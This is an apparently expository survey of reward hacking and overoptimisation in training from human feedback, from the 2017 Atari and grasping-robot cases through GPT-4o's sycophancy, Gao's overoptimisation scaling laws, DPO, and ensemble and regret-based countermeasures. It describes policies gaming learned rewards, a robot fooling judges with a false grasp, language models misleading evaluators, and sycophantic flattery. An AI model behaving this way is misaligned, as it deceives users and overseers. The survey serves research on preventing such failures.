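In the labels, the human judge preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The judge presumably meant to encourage exploration, but these preferences produced what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. For example, an agent that earns reward for walking towards an unexplored door may earn the most by doing so repeatedly.

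In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. Exploring the rooms is dangerous, so the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Suppose the predicted reward is 1 for a hit and −0.5 for a miss. An agent that misses a difficult ball and hits the next one receives a total of 0.5.

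This kind of help worked in Enduro and failed in Pong, possibly because falling behind in Enduro cancels the reward for progress. Judges in 2017 were instructed that being overtaken is bad, so an agent couldn't build up reward by repeatedly gaining on a car and dropping back. Potential shaping is harmless for the same reason, since it subtracts the bonus when the agent returns to where it started. A preference for hits has no balancing penalty unless judges dislike misses enough.

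Ordinary labelling mistakes caused part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers added random errors to simulated labels at the rates they had seen in people, 5 to 10 percent, performance barely dropped in most games but dropped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips are ties, few labels are informative, and a handful of wrong labels can do more damage.

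Human labels also arrived more slowly. The program labelled new clips after every round of 100,000 steps, but people labelled them only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The policy could therefore develop a new exploit for about 1.2 million steps before any human label counted against it. In the Pong case, faster labelling might not have helped, because the judges would have kept approving of the hits.

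### A hand in front of the camera

The clearest example of the same difficulty is the robot in OpenAI's 2017 announcement, which held its manipulator in front of the camera and so only appeared to grasp an object.

Every point on a straight line from the camera lens to an object lands on the same spot in the picture, so a hand anywhere on that line appears to touch the object. If the object is 100 centimetres from the lens and the hand is 80, the hand looks only 25 percent larger than it would at the object itself. A judge would have to notice that difference in a clip of a second or two.

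The illusion is also easier to learn than the task. A real grasp requires the hand to reach one place and close around the object, but the illusion works from many places along a line. A policy that moves at random will probably find the illusion first. Small updates don't prevent this. A hand that partly covers the object may already look better than one that misses it, so predicted reward can rise at every step.

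Collecting new labels makes this error worse. In the Atari experiments, new labels corrected exploits because the exploits looked bad to the people watching the clips. A false grasp looks good, so every new comparison with a failed attempt reinforces its high score. Even a reward model that receives the hand's exact position would not learn to score it lower, because the labels contain no information about depth.

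OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped judges estimate depth. This changed the labels but not the training method. Someone had to notice the trick first, and the judges' own answers would not have exposed it.

In its announcement, OpenAI says only that the robot trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for their simulated robots, but grasping isn't among the eight benchmark tasks or the new behaviours in their paper, so TRPO is only a reasonable guess here. OpenAI gave no numbers for this case, so the animation shows that a policy can learn to fool its judges, but not how often that happens.

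### Convincing answers to questions

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect in language models. They taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They then trained the model with PPO on a learned reward.

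They tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements people made, with no time limit, about answers and arguments for this kind of task. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask questions and compare two chatbots' answers.

To test the result, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers. The readers saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and didn't know whether an argument came from before or after PPO training. The table gives the results for 250 sampled questions:

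| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how often readers accepted the model's answer | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Readers' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| Readers' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training, although people accepted them more often. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases.

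Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50 percent. In the first column, readers went from doing slightly better than guessing to doing worse. If such readers had supplied labels for another round of training, most of their labels would have been wrong.

Before PPO training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more convincing. As a check, the researchers trained another model directly on whether its answers were correct. That model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggested that the flawed reward, not PPO itself, caused the problem.

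These numbers are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and argue that major bugs may account for much of the findings. They say the bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

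The original paper also has a programming experiment, but its reward came from unit tests rather than a learned model, so it has no bearing on reward models. For the question-answering results, the criticism means the size of the effect is unreliable. A faulty set-up can push a policy into strange behaviour that misleads people, and that would tell us little about ordinary training. The critics question whether these experiments demonstrate that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they don't question the general claim.

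### What people tend to prefer

The argument for that incentive rests on more than one experiment. Several recent papers cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues (2024) of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. One of them, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), summarises the analysis as finding that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. Agreeing with users in this way is called sycophancy.

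The first finding concerns the labels before any policy trains on them, so it applies whether the policy is trained with TRPO or PPO. A policy can exploit even a modest preference for flattery if agreement is easy to produce, so the finding doesn't mean that people prefer flattery to truth in most cases. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score compresses many human values, so training favours easily learned features that have often won approval, such as formatting or an authoritative tone.

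### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

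OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

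A weighted sum shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. With weights of 0.6 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, the candid answer leads by 0.28. With the weights swapped, the flattering answer leads by 0.08. A moderate change in weights can therefore reverse which answer training favours, after which further training increases the flattery.

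OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so they partly measured the same preference that the new reward signal trained the model to satisfy. OpenAI could therefore expect a good result whether or not the answers had improved.

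Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The account leaves the cause uncertain. To measure the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with every other change but without that signal, and it reported no such comparison. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so the recovery doesn't show which one caused the problem. OpenAI didn't say how much weight the new signal had or whether a neural network predicted the ratings. Something must have predicted them, because users had not yet rated the answers that the model produced during training.

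### Goblins in 2026

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a more trivial habit with better evidence. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The habit was concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. The personality's written instructions, which asked for playful language, were part of the reason. But the company also compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined.

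This is more direct evidence than anything in the GPT-4o account, because it compares the scores of similar answers under one reward. The investigators could make this comparison because mentions of goblins are easy to count. Flattery is much harder to define, and a word search can't find it. But OpenAI didn't publish a training run with the reward removed and everything else unchanged. It also didn't say whether the reward came from a model fitted to human choices or from a language model with written instructions, so the case may not involve errors in human labels.

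Neither account names the reinforcement learning algorithm, so they can't be used to judge whether a tighter step constraint or a stronger reference penalty would have prevented the behaviour. They also don't show how common such cases are, because a company can only report behaviours that someone has noticed, and it chooses which of those to publish.

Mentions of goblins also spread beyond the reward that favoured them. During training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI then found many creature words in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, the stage in which a model learns by imitation. It attributes this to answers produced under the flawed reward ending up among the examples for later training.

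OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. A reference penalty would offer little protection if the starting policy had already learned the habit from its examples, because the penalty would then help to preserve it.

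## Language models scored by a second reward model

Text tasks don't come with a true reward to plot against the predicted one, so researchers either pay people to judge policies at several stages of training or use a larger reward model instead. The experiments below use PPO unless otherwise stated, and none use TRPO.

### From torques to words

When a language model answers a prompt, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished answer. Computing the next state needs no simulator, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. The reward model is a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number. It scores the finished answer, and the discount factor is 1.

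Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. People picked the best of four texts for each prompt, so they read each prompt only once. The style tasks needed about 5,000 choices, and the summaries used up to 60,000.

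PPO replaced TRPO, and the reward now included the reference penalty. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy trains on

$$R(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's answers, the last term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and the policy now gives it 1,000 times its starting probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 1000 = 0.69$, which leaves a reward of 1.31.

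Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep answers varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In the style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent, because people judged only the style. In a test where a classifier trained on Amazon reviews supplied the reward, a policy trained without the penalty wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". An entropy bonus, which was also used to train the 2017 robots, produced gibberish too.

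A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training still favoured natural language. The judges had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The penalty kept the text fluent but didn't prevent the explicit content, because it measures distance from ordinary writing and not whether people want the text.

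The weight $\beta$ is hard to set because runs with the same weight and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting policy. In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust $\beta$ by up to 2 percent at a time to reach it. Their target for cheerful continuations was 10 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. At that distance the policy's answers are typically about 22,000 times as probable as they were under the starting policy. Ten nats over the 24 tokens of a continuation is 0.42 nats per token, about 40 times the limit of 0.01 used for one TRPO update in 2015.

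### Summaries that people liked less

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the reward becomes misleading. They trained a range of policies against one fixed reward model for summaries of Reddit posts, using different penalty weights. People then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

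Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

The appendix gives the weights and KL divergences for three policies trained with this reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The tilt formula gives roughly this pattern. If scores are normally distributed, the divergence is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so halving the weight from 0.10 to 0.05 should raise the divergence from 3.8 to 15.2.

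Stiennon and colleagues also published summaries from a policy at a divergence of about 250. One of them, for a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts, but the same misspelled verb, a row of question marks and a plea for help appear in summaries of unrelated posts, which suggests that the policy had learned particular wordings that the reward model scored too highly.

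This is the best evidence in the section that overoptimisation happens with real human preferences, because people provided both the training labels and the final judgements. But it covers only one reward model, and a divergence of 19 isn't harmful in itself. The paper's final policy of the same size reached a divergence of 18 with a newer reward model, and people preferred its summaries to the original authors' 61 percent of the time.

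### A large reward model in place of people

Mapping the whole curve with human judges would be expensive, because each point needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. After setting aside 10 percent of the pairs for testing, they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies, mostly of 1.2 billion parameters, against each frozen small model and recorded the gold score throughout.

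They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a reference penalty. The other, called best-of-$n$, does no training at all: the program samples $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 5.9, and for $n = 60{,}000$ it is only 10.0.

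Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the start. The square root is a natural scale because the divergence grows with the square of a small shift, as it did for Hopper's bell curves. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_n - \beta_n d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

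The constants with subscripts come from the fit and are unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and the subscripted $\beta$ sets how fast the errors offset that rise.

For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha_n - 2\beta_n d$, so the peak lies at $d = \alpha_n / 2\beta_n$ and has a height of $\alpha_n^2 / 4\beta_n$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$. Setting it to zero gives

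$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp\!\left( \frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}}{\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}} - 1 \right), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

Take invented values of $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.6$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.2$. Their ratio is 3, so the peak is at $d = e^2 = 7.4$:

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.14 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
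| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |

The gain changes little near its peak. Stopping at a divergence of 100 instead of 55 reduces it by about 6 percent, while continuing to 400 eliminates nearly all of it.

The best-of-$n$ formula is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they then ran the experiment up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is more of a convenient description, which they picked because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. It can't be right near the start, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$.

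Best-of-$n$ uses far less KL divergence than PPO for the same gain. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at equal predicted reward, human judges rated the two methods' summaries similarly, although PPO had moved farther from its starting policy. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. The same caution would apply to TRPO.

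### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the decline. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fitted all reward model sizes, and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ matter because the peak's position and height depend exponentially on $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$. If $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ drops from 0.2 to 0.18 in the example, the peak moves from a divergence of 55 to 106, and its height increases from 1.48 to 1.86.

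More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which has a loss of 0.693, so the 700 comparisons that were enough for a simulated robot would have had almost no effect here. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Training on them four times reduced the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score after optimisation unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and made the gold score much better.

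Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and training data. In the 2026 experiments by Shang and colleagues, however, ranking accuracy predicted the gain in true reward poorly, so it seems doubtful that this holds in general.

A policy of 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold score was nearly the same. This suggests that a more capable policy isn't automatically better at exploiting a reward model. However, the comparison included only two sizes, and the researchers thought neither policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

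They read the two constants as reflecting different kinds of error. Noise unrelated to quality slows the gain from the start and so lowers $\alpha$. Failures on answers unlike the training comparisons produce the $\beta$ term and the eventual fall. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping.

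### The reference penalty as a stopping rule

One of Gao's experiments varied the penalty weight, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL divergence, penalised policies did not have measurably higher gold scores than unpenalised ones, as they should have if the penalty made training safer. A larger weight made the policy settle nearer to the start, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping an unpenalised run early.

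The penalty raised the predicted score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between predicted and gold score. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other runs.

We expect this from the formula for the penalised optimum, though it looks odd for a penalty that nearly every language model pipeline included as a safeguard. In the one-state task, the penalty changes only where training stops, so it can't improve the path that training takes.

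The formula also suggests why the predicted score went up. Of all policies at a given KL divergence, the tilted one has the highest predicted reward, because any better one would also beat it on the penalised objective. Policies trained in practice fall short of this maximum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each divergence in their test with the review classifier, and PPO was still well below it after 2 million continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap. Some of PPO's divergence therefore comes from changes that don't raise the predicted reward. A penalty on divergence discourages these changes, so the policy gets more predicted reward for the same divergence. But the formula covers only predicted reward, which a policy can also increase by exploiting the reward model's errors more efficiently. In Gao's runs, the extra predicted reward brought no measurable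 gain in gold score.

The gibberish from 2019 fits this reading. Nothing stopped the unpenalised policy before it produced gibberish, whereas Gao's unpenalised policies improved to a useful level before getting worse.

A stopping rule is still useful. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, as it does for a series of TRPO steps in one direction, so a run that is safe now can soon be far past the peak in true reward. A penalty makes the divergence level off, but choosing the level still requires some measure of true reward.

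Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book, states that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. It cites no measurement, so Gao's result is stronger evidence. But that result comes from one combination of sizes, and the researchers had seen signs that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. It also concerns single answers to single prompts. Where actions affect later states, the penalised and unpenalised paths can differ, as they did in the glucose task.

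PPO's clipping, a form of step limit, also slows the drift from the starting policy. In the same paper, Gao and colleagues write that this indirect restraint appears to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit reference penalty, and that they don't know why. They didn't vary the clipping, so this is only a hint that step limits may do some good beyond delaying overoptimisation.

New labels, unlike a penalty, do change the path. Suppose people relabel and the program refits the reward model $k$ times, with the policy covering a distance of $d/k$ in each round. If distances add up and the constants stay the same from round to round, the total is

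$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k} \left( \alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k} \right) = R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) + \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$$

With the invented constants and $d = 7.4$, two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score from 1.48 to 2.50. The researchers derived the benefit of extra rounds from their fit and didn't test it. The prediction must fail for large $k$, because each round then covers a very short distance, where the formula isn't valid.

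### The same curve without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model altogether. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which turns the formula for the penalised optimum around. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy. The program can then fit the policy directly to people's choices. It samples no answers during training and needs neither PPO nor a step constraint.

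Policies trained without a separate reward model can also get worse when optimised too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty weights for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with the posters' own. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose penalties, policies often performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, so the decline didn't come from repeating the same comparisons.

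Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't establish which of these two formulas describes it better.

Policy size mattered more here than in Gao's experiments. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, and the largest was less prone to it, especially with IPO. The two findings needn't conflict, because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

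The cause may be different as well. The loss for a pair of answers depends only on how much the policy has changed the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.02. A policy that changes them to 0.03 and 0.01 has the same loss as one that changes them to 0.003 and 0.001. In the second case both answers have become rarer, and the probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues likewise trace the problem to an objective that leaves too much undetermined. Training doesn't search for high scores as PPO does, but the policy can still end up far from the data.

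Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, treat the problem as unsolved for newer algorithms. They train with RLOO and GRPO, using both clipped updates and a reference penalty, and describe policies that gain reward through length, formatting or emojis while the reward model stays fixed. They also report that late in training, a policy's answers to the same prompt become so alike that the reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. Win rates improved when they let the reward model adapt to the policy, which suggests that the fixed reward model had limited the policy. This agrees with Gao's account of the cause, but a higher win rate doesn't show where the curve peaks or whether its shape is the same under GRPO.

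### What a gold model cannot show

Gao's design treats the gold model's scores as the truth, even when they are wrong. The researchers name this as the main limitation, because people's labels can differ from what people actually want, and the experiment cannot measure that difference.

A gold model can inherit large errors from the human labels it is fitted to. Ziegler's 2019 summarisation policies, for example, mostly learned to copy. With 60,000 labels, 71 percent of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts were copied from the post, as were 98 percent in summaries of news articles. Human judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. Ziegler et al. suspected that many judges checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A gold model fitted to such labels would reward copying, the smaller models would learn this from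 it, and the gold score would rise as the policy copied more.

Reward models can also share mistakes that people don't make. The appendix by Stiennon and colleagues allows a rough check. On pairs of summaries from one policy, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with the researchers' choices 78.0 percent of the time, and one with 1.3 billion agreed 72.2 percent. If their disagreements with the researchers were independent, the two models would agree in $0.780 \times 0.722 + 0.220 \times 0.278 = 62$ percent of cases, but they agreed in 78.8 percent. Part of the excess must come from the researchers' own mistakes, since they agreed among themselves only about 73 percent of the time. The rest probably reflects errors the models share, as both came from the same family and learned from the same comparisons.

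Overrating length is probably one error that reward models share. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time. If a gold model and a smaller model both overrate length, a policy can raise both scores by padding its answers, and the gold curve would peak later than a curve of human ratings. GPT-4's judgements of the DPO summaries may have the same bias.

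As Lambert describes it, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference data in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They trained the policy on one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Because the two models learned from different comparisons, this method exposes errors specific to one half of the data. It would miss errors in how people judge or in how such networks extrapolate, because both models would share them.

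## Experiments on countermeasures

A remedy for exploitation can change the score the policy trains on, the comparisons used to train the reward model, or how far the policy may move, or it can remove the reward model altogether. Researchers have tried all of these with PPO, GRPO and related algorithms, but none of the experiments below used TRPO.

### Marking down scores on which reward models disagree

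If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will usually get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of this defence on language models. They trained five reward models and combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance,

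$$\hat r_{\text{disc}} = \text{mean}(\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_5) - \lambda\, \text{variance}(\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_5)$$

Here are three invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, overrated by one model | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| B, scored correctly | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C, overrated by all | 5 from all five | 5 | 5 | 5 |

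A policy trained on the mean prefers A to B, while the other two rules prefer B. All three prefer C.

The experiment followed the design by Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, supplied the labels and measured the result. In some runs the researchers made 25 percent of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, optimising the lowest or the discounted score caused no overoptimisation. The final gold score was up to about 75 percent higher than with a single reward model when labels were noisy, and up to about 30 percent higher when they weren't. Optimising the mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

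Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding the penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it and barely reduced the gain from training. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced the gain.

Coste and colleagues note that using the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate. Their five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. If judges prefer flattery, all five models learn to reward it, as with answer C. The noisy labels don't test this case because random mistakes favour no particular kind of answer. The ensemble that removed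 the false peaks in the two-room grid world also worked only because its networks made different errors.

### Hedging against the worst plausible error

In May 2026, Wang, Liu and Blanchet argued that this kind of caution is often excessive. Suppose an adversary may change the scores of all answers to one prompt by a total of $\delta$. Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best return after the most damaging change. For a policy $\pi$ this means maximising

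$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i$$

The second term penalises the policy for concentrating on any single answer, however good the answer is. The researchers instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's return and the best return available under the same changed scores. Up to a constant, this means maximising

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \max_i \left( \hat r_i - \delta \pi_i \right)$$

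The adversary now does the most damage by raising the score of an answer that already scores well but that the policy rarely produces. The policy limits this damage by giving such answers some probability. In practice, the program adds a bonus to the predicted reward, largest for high-scoring answers with low probability, and then runs an ordinary GRPO update. The budget $\delta$ grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy, since scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from it.

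The researchers' correction changes the score itself, and they use KL divergence only to set this budget. In their view, a KL limit contains the damage by restricting how far the policy is optimised against a flawed score, but does not fix the score.

They trained a language model of 0.5 billion parameters on a reward model that agreed with a larger, held-out one on 85.7 percent of pairs. The table gives the highest average score that each method reached on the held-out model, relative to the start, over five runs:

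| Method | Peak held-out score | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret correction | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, discounted score | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case return | 0.79 | 33 |

Both ensembles peaked below plain PPO. This may not contradict the 2023 results, because Coste and colleagues mostly compared scores at the end of a fixed amount of training, when a policy trained on a single reward model may already have passed its peak. A cautious score can improve the end of a run without raising its highest point. The two studies also used different models and data.

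The table has no entry for PPO or GRPO with a reference penalty, so it doesn't directly test the argument about KL limits. The researchers also used the held-out model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. A developer would need a similarly trustworthy evaluator to do the same.

This correction can't help when the reward model ranks a wrong answer first. In the three-action Hopper example, the reward model gives spinning 1.5, hopping 0.8 and standing 0.2, although spinning's true reward is 0. With $\delta = 1$, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret spins 85 percent of the time and hops 15 percent. With $\delta = 2$, it spins 67 percent and hops 32 percent. As $\delta$ grows, the policy approaches choosing the three actions equally often, which gives a true return of 0.33, less than the starting policy's 0.44. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is at least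 as good as optimising the worst-case return, but the proof assumes that the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

### Refitting the reward model without new labels

A reward model can also become outdated because it stays fixed while the policy changes. In January 2026, Huang and colleagues described a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes as it processes an answer. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text, and the hidden states get more weight as training proceeds.

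After each policy update, the program takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats them as a comparison. It then refits only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, so that similar answers don't all get nearly the same reward.

With RLOO and a policy of 8 billion parameters, the method raised the win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 30.2 percent with a fixed reward model to 38.2 percent. Refitting the scoring layer alone gave 31.8 percent, so most of the gain depended on the hidden states. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4 percent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. GRPO gave similar gains, and the method also improved summaries of Reddit posts.

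But the new comparisons come from the reward model's own scores. If it scores spinning above hopping, the program records spinning as the winner, and refitting the model on that comparison strengthens the mistake. The fresh labels that corrected exploits on Atari, by contrast, came from a judge outside the reward model. The higher accuracy shows that a policy's hidden states contain useful information about quality, but those states can't provide a preference that neither network has learned.

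### Repairing a reward with targeted comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect new comparisons, chosen to expose the errors that the policy is exploiting. Their method, published in October 2025, starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction $g$ to it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and refits $g$.

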